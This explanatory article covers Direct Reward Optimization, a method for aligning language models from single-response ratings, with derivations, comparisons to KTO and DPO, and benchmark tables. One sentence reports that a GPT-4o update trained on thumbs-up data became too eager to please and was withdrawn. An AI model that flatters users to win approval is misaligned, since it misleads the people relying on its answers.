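# Direct Reward Optimization (DRO): aligning language models from single-trajectory ratings

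## Why is it hard to train a language model on single ratings?

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on ratings of single responses. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed it in May of that year; most of them worked at Google DeepMind. The typical raw material is the log of a chat service, where a user types a prompt, reads the one response that comes back and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. (The abbreviation also stands for distributionally robust optimisation, an unrelated idea.)

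### Single ratings and preference pairs

Most methods for aligning language models with human wishes use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. A single-trajectory record has a prompt x, only one response y, and a rating r. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is a sequence of actions, which here are the words of the response. The rating can be any number, such as 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down.

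Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe. A single-trajectory record contains the request, the recipe and a thumbs-down. A preference pair contains the request, two recipes and a mark showing that the second was preferred, but it doesn't show whether either recipe was good. The single record doesn't show how its recipe compares with others the model might have written.

Richemond and colleagues argue for single ratings mainly on grounds of cost and quantity. Companies generally pay raters to compare pairs, while users rate single responses in passing and could do so on a much larger scale. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had made much the same argument in *KTO* for their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human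 preference data costs about $500,000. Delivery typically takes six weeks, and a good part of the early batches is likely to be thrown away.

Richemond and colleagues also argue that pairs get harder to judge as models improve, because the rater has to choose between two strong answers. This argument seems weaker, because a user who cannot tell which of two strong answers is better will probably give both a thumbs-up, and those ratings also carry little information.

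The argument that single ratings are more abundant than pairs also needs qualification. Some chat services occasionally show users two responses and ask which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies how to filter these labels, which come without quality control. Many teams avoid human raters altogether and have another AI model compare responses, as Lambert notes. Single ratings are plentiful in absolute terms, but few responses receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a response. That was still enough for a training set of a million examples, in which a response without a heart counted as a negative. Companies with very large user bases therefore get this data almost for free, unlike laboratories without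 users.

Companies do train on such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. (OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, because the model had become too eager to please.)

### Policies, and training online or offline

So single ratings are usable, but training on them directly from a fixed log is hard. The reason is easier to see if we treat a language model as a probability distribution.

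A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y|x). Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when training makes some responses more likely, it must make others less likely.

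The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed starting model, usually one already trained to imitate good example responses (supervised fine-tuning). The behaviour policy, μ, is whatever produced the logged responses. It may be an older model or a mixture of several, and the people doing the training may not know which.

In online training, the model keeps writing new responses, and the algorithm adjusts the model based on their scores. Users can't rate thousands of new responses on demand, so developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements, to score them. This is the classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can work from single ratings. Han and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on the heart reactions and then optimised a chatbot against it. But this approach requires an extra model and a lot of text generation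 during training.

Offline training uses only the fixed dataset. Richemond and colleagues chose it because it is simpler and takes less computation. They also considered correcting the logged responses by importance sampling, which gives more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. Those weights can vary greatly between responses, which makes the estimates noisy.

### What the training should achieve

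Online RLHF and DRO share one objective. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E stands for the average over responses that the policy itself would write. The first term is the expected rating. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and τ, the regularisation strength, sets its weight. (Many papers call it β.)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, here the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref. The log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is positive if training has made response y to prompt x more likely and negative if less likely. If the response's probability has doubled, the log-ratio is about 0.69. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from π, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

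Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a model trained only to maximise ratings can get worse in other ways, such as producing ungrammatical text. The penalty is there to prevent this. Its weight, τ, has to be balanced, because the policy barely changes when τ is large and can over-optimise when τ is small.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ), summed over all possible responses y

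Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, derives it in a few steps. Write the KL term as an average log-ratio, divide the objective by τ and flip its sign. The task is now to minimise the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ)) ].

This has the form of a KL divergence between π and the denominator, except that the denominator's values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a distribution and leaves an extra term, −log Z(x), that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is the denominator divided by Z(x).

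The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's rating, then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1.

### Why the partition function matters

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the form that matters for single ratings:

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with V*(x) = τ log Z(x)

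The left side of the equation is the rating minus V*(x), the optimal value, which depends only on the prompt. The right side is the change that training should make to the response's probability. A response should become more likely if its rating is above V*(x) and less likely if its rating is below it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this number. With τ set to 1 and every response given a reward of either 1 or 0, we can compare a prompt that the reference policy usually handles well with one that it usually gets wrong.

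| Prompt | Reference responses that earn a thumbs-up | Z | V* | New probability after a thumbs-up | New probability after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2.55 | 0.93 | 1.07 × the old | 0.39 × the old |
| Hard | 10% | 1.17 | 0.16 | 2.32 × the old | 0.85 × the old |

A thumbs-up on the easy prompt looks the same in the log as a thumbs-up on the hard one. It should hardly change the model on the easy prompt, where the model was already doing well, but it should more than double the probability of the response on the hard one. A thumbs-down calls for a larger correction on the easy prompt than on the hard one. Without the value of Z, an algorithm cannot distinguish these cases.

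Leaving the term out does not help, because that is the same as setting V* to zero. Every response with a thumbs-up would then have to become 2.72 times as likely. On the easy prompt, these responses already have 90% of the probability, so their new total would be about 245%, which is impossible.

Computing Z(x) by summing over every possible response is also impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible responses of a hundred tokens, and each would need a rating. Estimating Z(x) by sampling is difficult too. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over responses from the reference policy, and the exponential lets rare, very high ratings dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if ratings follow a standard normal distribution and τ is 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about 10^40 samples.

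That figure is for ratings with a long upper tail, such as a reward model's scores, and should not be applied to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When a rating can only be 0 or 1, Z depends only on the share of reference responses that would earn a thumbs-up, and a few dozen rated responses to the same prompt would often be enough to estimate it well. But a user log contains only one response per prompt, and that response came from μ, which may differ from the reference policy.

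### How pairs make the problem disappear

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs without using a reward model, generating text or computing Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method. The paper's first author, Rafael Rafailov, also co-wrote the DRO paper.

The trick depends on an assumption about how people choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

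σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal and 73% if the first is higher by 1. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Now write each reward as the equation above gives it, τ times the log-ratio plus V*(x), and subtract the reward of the worse response, y_l, from that of the better one, y_w:

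r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = τ · log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − τ · log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same V*(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference between two log-ratios, which can be computed by running both responses through the policy and the reference policy. DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy and trains it to maximize the probability of the preferences in the data. Its loss for one pair is −log σ of the difference between the log-ratios.

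The absolute level of the rewards drops out together with V*. DPO constrains only the margin between the two responses, so the probability of the better one can fall during training as long as the probability of the worse one falls faster. Lambert illustrates this side effect with a real training run. It is often acceptable to people who have paired responses, because DPO lets them avoid a sum they can't compute.

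With a single rating, V*(x) stays in the equation as an unknown because there is no second record for the same prompt to subtract. The rating is in the log, and the log-ratio is easy to compute. Subtracting a record from another prompt doesn't cancel V*(x), because the two prompts have different values. The values of the easy and hard prompts in the table differ by 0.78, which is most of the distance between a thumbs-down and a thumbs-up. Matrenok and colleagues give this obstacle as the reason offline methods of this family came to rely on comparisons between responses.

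Any method for single ratings needs a substitute for V*(x). KTO measures each response against a reference point. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), BCO, a later method for the same kind of data, differs from KTO mainly in how it sets that point. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch, which is false for the two prompts in the table. They wanted a separate value for each prompt, which they had to get from a log where a prompt may occur only once.

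## How does DRO turn a rating into a training signal?

Richemond and colleagues get the missing value by learning it. A second neural network reads the prompt and outputs a number, V(x). Training adjusts this network and the policy together until they satisfy the equation that holds for the optimal pair:

r(x,y) − V(x) = τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

### The loss

With V(x) supplied, the algorithm can compute both sides for a single logged record. They will not match at first. Call the gap between them δ:

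δ = r(x,y) − V(x) − τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The DRO loss is half the average squared gap over the data:

L(π, V) = ½ · E[δ²]

The behaviour policy μ affects training only through which responses are in the log. Its probabilities do not appear in the loss, so a company can train on responses from several old models without knowing which model wrote each one. Importance sampling would need those probabilities, because its weights divide by μ(y|x).

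Richemond and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that π* and V* together minimise this loss, and that no other pair does so if μ and π_ref have the same support. (The support of a distribution is the set of responses with a probability above zero.) The proof is short. An average of squares cannot be negative, and the loss is zero for π* and V* because they satisfy the equation exactly. Any other pair with zero loss would also have to satisfy it for every possible response, so its policy would have the form

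π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / exp(V(x)/τ).

The probabilities on the left sum to one, so exp(V(x)/τ) must equal the sum of the numerators, which is the partition function Z(x). Therefore, V = V* and π = π*.

DRO avoids summing over all possible responses because a language model's probabilities add up to one by construction, and V* is the only value that fits both this fact and the ratings. So the algorithm doesn't need to enforce any link between the two networks.

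Without the condition on the support, very different policies can have zero loss. Suppose that 90% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, but the log contains only good ones, all with a thumbs-up. With τ = 1, the loss is zero for a policy that always gives a good response if V is 0.895, for an unchanged policy if V is 1, and for a policy that gives a good response only a third of the time if V is 2. Language models give almost any text a probability above zero, so μ and π_ref usually share a support formally. But the theorem is about an average over all possible responses, and a real log has at most a handful per prompt.

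### Two prompts with the same thumbs-up

The table uses the same easy and hard prompts as before, for which the reference policy gives a good response 90% and 10% of the time, respectively, and τ is still 1. It shows the change in log-probability that makes the gap δ zero, first with each prompt's own V* and then with a single V for both prompts, halfway between the two V* values.

| Prompt | V | Change after a thumbs-up | Change after a thumbs-down |
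|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.935 | +0.065 | −0.935 |
| Hard | 0.159 | +0.841 | −0.159 |
| Either, with a shared V | 0.547 | +0.453 | −0.547 |

With the shared V, a thumbs-up has the same target on both prompts. This target is about seven times the right size on the easy prompt and about half the right size on the hard one.

No policy can reach the shared targets, though, because the probabilities would add up to 147% on the easy prompt and 68% on the hard one. The policy with the lowest loss is therefore a compromise. Suppose that each prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and that the logged responses were sampled from the reference policy. The lowest-loss policy then gives the good response 95% of the time on the easy prompt, close to the optimal 96%, but 39% of the time on the hard prompt, where the optimum is 23%.

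So the policy overshoots on the hard prompt, even though its target for a thumbs-up was too low. When V is too high, the target probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the policy has to assign the remainder to some response. Much of it goes to the good response, which makes up only a tenth of the log, so a large error there adds little to the loss. It was luck that this rare response was a good one. A real model has countless possible responses that almost never occur in the log, and any of them, good or not, could absorb the remainder while adding almost nothing to the loss.

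### A training step in DRO-V

DRO-V, the main algorithm, minimises the loss by gradient descent on both networks. For each record in a batch, it computes δ and uses it twice:

gradient for the value network = −δ · ∇V(x)

gradient for the policy = −τ · δ · ∇log π(y|x)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises both V(x) and the probability of the response when δ is positive and lowers both when δ is negative.

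For a fixed policy, the best value, V^π(x), is the average of r − τ · log(π/π_ref) over the logged responses to the prompt. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the log-ratio is zero and V^π is the average rating. If the logged responses were sampled from the reference policy, this average is 0.10 on the hard prompt. A response with a thumbs-up then has a gap of 0.90, and the update makes it more likely. As its log-ratio grows, the gap shrinks, reaching zero when the log-ratio is 0.841 and V^π is 0.159.

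Writing out δ splits the policy gradient into a reward term and a penalty:

−τ · [ (r − V) · ∇log π − (τ/2) · ∇(log(π/π_ref))² ]

The reward term looks like ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning, where each response becomes more or less likely according to how good it was. The penalty differs from the KL penalty of online RLHF, which requires responses from the current policy. An offline algorithm doesn't generate any, so DRO penalises the squared log-ratio on the logged responses. The two penalties have the same gradient if the logged responses come from the current policy, but their gradients generally differ otherwise.

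The squared penalty suits logged data better than the KL penalty does. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. Two of them, Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, also worked on DRO. In a small simulation with data from the reference policy, training converged to π* with the squared penalty but failed to reach it with the KL penalty. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, again using only the reference policy's responses, and the squared penalty gave better peak accuracy. The advantage seems to depend on how far the data are from the current policy, since they found no significant difference when they mixed replayed responses with fresh ones.

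Tang and colleagues also note that the gradient of the squared penalty grows with response length, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. They recommend reducing τ proportionally as responses get longer, which is awkward when a dataset mixes one-line answers with essays.

In DRO-V, Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy update by 1/τ. The policy gradient has a factor of τ that the value gradient lacks, and they suspected that this imbalance made the joint loss hard to optimise. The rescaling changes how fast the two networks learn relative to each other, but not the point at which both gradients are zero. They report that it worked better, though it is not obvious why, since their optimiser, AdaFactor, already scales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

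The printed algorithm appears to contain a misprint here. Dividing the policy gradient by τ leaves a factor of τ/2 in front of the squared penalty, but the pseudocode has ½. The two are equal at τ = 1, the default in the experiments. At any other setting, training with the pseudocode would stop changing a response's probability when its log-ratio reached r − V, instead of the correct (r − V)/τ. At τ = 5, the log-ratio would reach five times its intended value.

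The other choice was to keep the policy and the value function in separate networks. Sharing one network would save memory, but when Richemond and colleagues tried computing the value from the policy's outputs, it worked less well than using two networks. They also found that using several values per batch worked better than using one. They describe these as one value per token, although the loss they define requires one per prompt.

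### Why V is more than a baseline

Subtracting a number, called a baseline, from the reward is an old reinforcement learning technique for making updates less noisy. When the responses come from the current policy, the baseline doesn't change the average update. A baseline that is too low by c adds c · ∇log π(y|x) to every update, which pushes up the probability of every sampled response. But the policy samples responses in proportion to their probabilities, so on average this would scale all the probabilities up by the same factor. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the added terms average to zero.

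The cancellation fails with a log because the responses come from μ. Raising the probability of all of them follows the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the log, which favours whatever μ writes more often than π does. A V that is too low therefore also trains the policy to imitate the log, including its bad responses, and a V that is too high pushes the policy away from the log.

Richemond and colleagues point out that removing V or replacing it with some other function would bias the update. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, extend this point to a broad class of updates that learn from another policy's responses. They prove that there are only two ways for such an update to leave π* in place once training has reached it. One is to weight each response by importance sampling, whose variance typically grows exponentially with response length. The other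 is to include the log-ratio penalty and subtract a baseline that equals V*(x) when the policy is optimal. DRO does the second, so if its V differed from V*, its updates would generally move even an optimal policy away from the optimum.

Cao and colleagues also show that a deliberately low baseline can help when a log covers only some of the possible responses. The added imitation keeps the policy near the logged responses, so a guarantee on the result requires weaker conditions. Underestimating V is therefore probably safer than overestimating it.

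How much harm does a wrong V do? Richemond and colleagues answer this in Proposition 1. Hold V fixed at some imperfect function, train the policy to the lowest loss, and call the result π_V. Then for every response

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/τ) · max |(V^{π_V}(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|,

where the maximum is over all responses to the prompt. The first factor is the error in V, measured against the best value for the trained policy. The second is the mismatch between the trained policy and the one that wrote the log. The bound is zero if either vanishes, so an error in V is harmless when μ equals π_V, just as with an ordinary baseline.

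In the two-response version of the hard prompt, with V fixed at 0.547, the log-probability of the good response ends up 0.52 too high, within the bound of 1.35. The bound is much looser for real text. If a policy is 5% more likely than μ to choose each token of a 200-token response, the ratio π_V/μ for the whole response is about 17,000. Proposition 1 shows which errors matter, but developers can't use it to work out how accurate the value network has to be.

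### DRO-P, without a value network

A second network costs memory and computation, so Richemond and colleagues also tried to eliminate V. The best value for a given policy is an average, V^π(x), and substituting it into the loss turns the squared gap into a variance:

L(π) = ½ · E[ Var( r(x,y) − τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) ]

The variance is over different responses to the same prompt. It is zero for the optimal policy, because r − τ · log(π*/π_ref) equals V*(x) for every response.

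A single response gives no estimate of a variance. With two responses to the same prompt the problem goes away, and the loss becomes the squared difference between

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) and τ · log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − τ · log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

V cancels, as it does in DPO. The resulting loss is close to IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss on preference pairs. IPO pulls every pair towards the same margin because its data record only which response won. This loss uses the difference between the two ratings, so the margin is larger for a clear win than for a narrow one. But it needs two responses to compare, so it is no longer a method for single-trajectory data.

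DRO-P needs only one response per prompt because it takes the variance across the batch, where every record has a different prompt. This is equivalent to using the batch average as V for every prompt, and it has the same flaw as the shared value in the table. The batch variance includes differences between prompts as well as between responses, so the loss is above zero even for π*, and training will distort the policy to make easy and hard prompts look more alike. Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-P still improved on the SFT model but did less well than DRO-V.

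The gradient the paper prints for DRO-P also differs from the one that follows from its loss. It multiplies the penalty by τ instead of τ/2, and it doesn't subtract the batch average from the rating. The missing subtraction did little harm in the paper's experiments because the ratings had been shifted to average zero. If a thumbs-up were rated 1 and a thumbs-down 0, a thumbs-down would contribute nothing to the reward term.

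In later work, the name DRO sometimes refers to something other than DRO-V. *ShiQ* (2025), which proposes a different fine-tuning algorithm, uses "DRO" for one of its baselines, a variance form with only a policy network.

### Mixed ratings and prompts that occur once

Theorem 1 treats the rating as a fixed number for each prompt and response, but users disagree. Suppose that 100 people rate the same recipe and 70 of them give it a thumbs-up. No policy and value can match both 1 and 0, so the loss can't reach zero. A squared error is smallest at the mean, however. If f stands for V plus τ times the log-ratio, the average squared gap over these records is

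(0.7 − f)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 comes from disagreement among the ratings and doesn't depend on either network. The 100 mixed ratings therefore train the model exactly as 100 ratings of 0.7 would. Random misclicks add noise to training, but on average they affect what the model learns only by shifting the mean rating. The drawback is that DRO ignores the spread of opinion. On a five-star scale, a response that half the users rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same effect as one that everybody rates 3.

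A more serious problem arises when every prompt occurs only once, as in much of a chat log. The value network can then memorise the ratings. If V(x) equals the rating of each record and the policy stays at the reference policy, δ is zero everywhere, so the loss is at its minimum even though the model has learned nothing. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because it applies to an average over many responses to each prompt, where a single V(x) can't match both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

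DRO-V therefore depends on a value network that generalises across prompts. If the network has learned from other records that recipe requests usually get a thumbs-up, it will predict a high value for a new one. A thumbs-down then leaves a large negative gap, and the policy has to change to close it. This should work reasonably well on the first pass through the data, because the network has not yet been trained on the rating it is predicting. With every further pass, the risk grows that the network memorises individual ratings and closes the gap itself. A smaller value network or fewer passes would reduce that risk, but a network that can't tell easy prompts from hard ones would have the same errors as a shared V.

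Richemond and colleagues do not discuss memorisation, and their experiments did not test the worst case, because the same prompt could appear in their data with several responses and different ratings, which no single value can match.

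## How does DRO compare with KTO and DPO?

KTO trains on the same single-trajectory data as DRO but has no value network. It therefore needs less compute and avoids the memorisation problem, but it has no separate value for each prompt.

### KTO's loss

KTO starts from a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, and turns the response's log-ratio into a score v:

desirable: v = λ_D · σ(τ · (log-ratio − z₀))

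undesirable: v = λ_U · σ(τ · (z₀ − log-ratio))

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is whichever weight applies, so training maximises the average score v. The score is high when a desirable response's log-ratio is far above the reference point z₀, or when an undesirable response's log-ratio is far below it.

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. If training raises log-ratios indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and the score doesn't improve. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. They use this average, or zero if it is negative, as z₀ for the whole batch.

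The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. When one label is much rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising its weight until the total weight of the desirable responses is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) bases a method for code on the KTO loss.

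### Does KTO assume a constant partition function?

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO gives every prompt in a batch the same partition function. KTO's loss contains no partition function, so the objection must be about the loss's effect, which is visible in the first update.

At the start of training, z₀ and every log-ratio are zero. KTO then pushes each desirable response up with strength λ_D · τ/4 and each undesirable one down with strength λ_U · τ/4, whatever the prompt. In DRO, the push is proportional to r − V(x). With ratings of 1 and 0 and equal weights, KTO therefore starts out like DRO with V fixed at 0.5 for every prompt, up to a constant factor. If the weights exactly offset the imbalance between the two labels, the matching V is the share of desirable responses in the dataset.

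The objection is right about the effect, but the shared z₀ doesn't cause it. An exact z₀ for each prompt would also start at zero, because the KL divergence doesn't depend on the ratings. Even for the optimal policy at τ = 1, z₀ would be only 0.03 on the easy prompt from the earlier tables, where V* is 0.93, and 0.07 on the hard one, where V* is 0.16.

As with any wrong V, this does harm on average only when the responses come from a policy other than the one being trained. On an old log, KTO will tend to imitate the logged responses for prompts where most earned a thumbs-up and move away from them for prompts where most earned a thumbs-down.

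The two methods also aim for different final policies. If the labels are consistent, KTO's score rises whenever probability moves from a bad response to a good one, so the best possible policy gives only good responses. Training stops short of that because the sigmoid flattens or the run ends. DRO has a definite target, which at τ = 1 is 96% good responses on the easy prompt and 23% on the hard one. At τ = 0.1, the target on the hard prompt is also above 99.9%.

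### The argument for KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to maximise how much people value the responses, rather than to reach π*. They took their model of value from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, become less sensitive to changes the further it lies from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a prompt-specific amount to every reward leaves π* unchanged but, with a fixed reference point, changes how much people value the responses, so the two goals are different.

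KTO's link to psychology is loose, though. Kahneman and Tversky's median subject weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, while KTO weights the two equally by default and its recommended range favours gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text.

The practical argument seems stronger. KTO's sigmoid is steepest at z₀ and flattens on both sides, so a response with an extreme log-ratio has almost no influence on training. Suppose a user gave a bad response a thumbs-up by mistake, and training on similar records has since lowered its log-ratio to −50. With τ at 0.1 and z₀ near zero, KTO's gradient for that response is about 3% of its maximum. With DRO's squared loss, the gradient grows with the gap between the rating minus V and τ times the log-ratio. If the rating is 0.5 above V, that gap has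 grown from 0.5 at the start of training to 5.5, which makes the gradient from the mistaken rating eleven times as large.

The drawback is that KTO also neglects correctly labelled responses that are hard to learn, because it can't distinguish them from mislabelled ones. If this causes underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller τ and more passes through the data.

They also tested alternatives to the sigmoid by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm, which keeps pushing up the probability of desirable responses however unlikely they have become, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 42.5%. Replacing it with a straight line lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 6.1%. This second result is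 little evidence about DRO, because DRO's squared loss penalises large log-ratios, while a straight line does nothing to restrain the policy.

### The T5 experiment

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on UltraFeedback too. They rescaled the ratings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and fine-tuned two sizes of T5, an older Google language model, starting from versions already trained to follow instructions. They used PaLM 2, another Google model, to pick the more helpful response in each pair. The win rates are averages over five sets of 1,000 test prompts, with standard deviations of about one percentage point.

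| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the SFT model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the SFT model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

They ran further tests on the smaller model to see which parts of DRO-V mattered. Regularisation strength made a large difference for both methods, as these win rates against the SFT model show:

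| τ | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The learning rate mattered less. DRO-V's win rate stayed between 78.4% and 78.9% when both networks used rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and it dropped noticeably, to 73.7%, only at the lowest rate, 10⁻⁵. When only the value network's rate changed, the win rate rose from 76.8% at the lowest rate to 79.1% at the highest.

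The number of networks used for the policy and value mattered most to DRO-V's performance. In shorter runs of 10,000 steps, DRO-V with two networks and several values per batch had a 76.6% win rate against the SFT model. With a single network for both policy and value, its win rate was only 55.5%, so the extra memory needed for a second network is hard to avoid.

Another of these short runs comes close to testing the objection to KTO. With two networks but only one value for the whole batch, DRO-V won 72.1% against the SFT model, 4.5 points less than with several values. Sharing a value therefore hurts performance somewhat, but this version still did better against the SFT model than KTO did after 40,000 steps at its best setting. Most of DRO-V's lead on the smaller model must have come from something other than having several values.

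### Was the comparison fair to KTO?

One possible explanation for DRO-V's advantage over KTO is that DRO-V trained on the full numerical ratings. KTO needs two labels, so Richemond and colleagues called a response desirable if its rating was above the average of its batch. This discards the difference between an excellent response and a slightly better than average one. A middling response could also be desirable in one batch and undesirable in the next, depending on the other 31 records. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving extreme ratings more weight when KTO trains on scores, but this baseline weighted all responses equally. DRO would not have this advantage with real thumbs-up data, which has only two ratings.

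Tuning may also help explain KTO's weaker results. KTO did best at τ = 5, the highest of the three values tried, so a value outside that range might have worked better. At τ = 5 the sigmoid is so narrow that once a response's log-ratio is 1 away from z₀, its gradient falls to about 3% of its initial strength. A 200-token response gets that far when each token becomes just 0.5% more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values between 0.01 and 0.5, though for larger and newer models than T5. They also found KTO more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and Richemond and colleagues report no search over learning rates for KTO. Richemond and colleagues present DRO-V's τ of 1 as an untuned default, but it was also the best of the same three values.

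DRO-V's lead over KTO in win rate against the SFT model was 11.4 points at 770 million parameters but only 3.3 points at 3 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially as the larger models trained for half as many steps and reused the smaller model's values of τ.

The judge may also have favoured DRO-V for the length of its answers. Language models used as judges often prefer longer answers, and DRO-V's answer is longer in most of the eight examples in the paper. In one example, the task was to say whether a product review was good or bad. KTO's model replied "Good Review", while DRO-V's wrote a long paragraph that called the review both positive and ambivalent. Richemond and colleagues say the judge often rewarded a mix of helpfulness and concision, but they don't report average answer lengths.

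More importantly, the experiment did not test the kind of data DRO was proposed for. Ethayarajh and colleagues class UltraFeedback as synthetic feedback, which means that the ratings came from an AI model, not from users. The experiment also did not test prompts that occur only once, whereas KTO has been tested on such prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations rated by volunteers, and kept only one response per prompt. The resulting model beat the dataset's own target responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full set of pairs. The margins of error are almost four points, so the two are level, but KTO used 72% less data.

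Richemond and colleagues did not include a DPO baseline, although preference pairs can be formed from several rated responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on UltraFeedback, and KTO scored 13.5 points higher on GSM8K. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results are not enough to conclude that DRO also beats DPO.

In theory, DRO and DPO are closer to each other than to KTO, since both aim for an optimum of the form π_ref · exp(r/τ)/Z. They therefore share a weakness that Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in DPO. If most people prefer one response but the reference policy strongly favours another, the optimal policy can still favour the less popular one. This happens in DRO when the difference in ratings is small compared with τ.

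### A test on mathematics

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares DRO, KTO and DPO as baselines for its own method, Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO). For each training problem, the researchers sampled 20 solutions from the starting model and marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. DRO and KTO therefore trained on the same binary labels, which removes the main flaw of the T5 experiment. DPO trained on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. A fourth baseline, rejection sampling, trained the model to imitate only the correct solutions.

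The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved when it always chose its most likely next token. MATH is a set of competition problems. The last model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after extra training on long chains of reasoning.

| Model and test | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | DRO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, GSM8K | 53.60 | 63.46 | 50.49 | 62.92 | 64.51 |
| Gemma 7B, MATH | 21.74 | 23.18 | 18.56 | 24.56 | 24.90 |
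| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 84.15 | 85.35 | 86.35 | 86.73 | 87.95 |
| Qwen2 7B, MATH | 57.50 | 58.68 | 58.84 | 58.50 | 59.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.03 | 82.03 | 78.62 | 79.91 | 83.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 71.40 | 68.16 | 61.26 | 66.92 | 74.22 |

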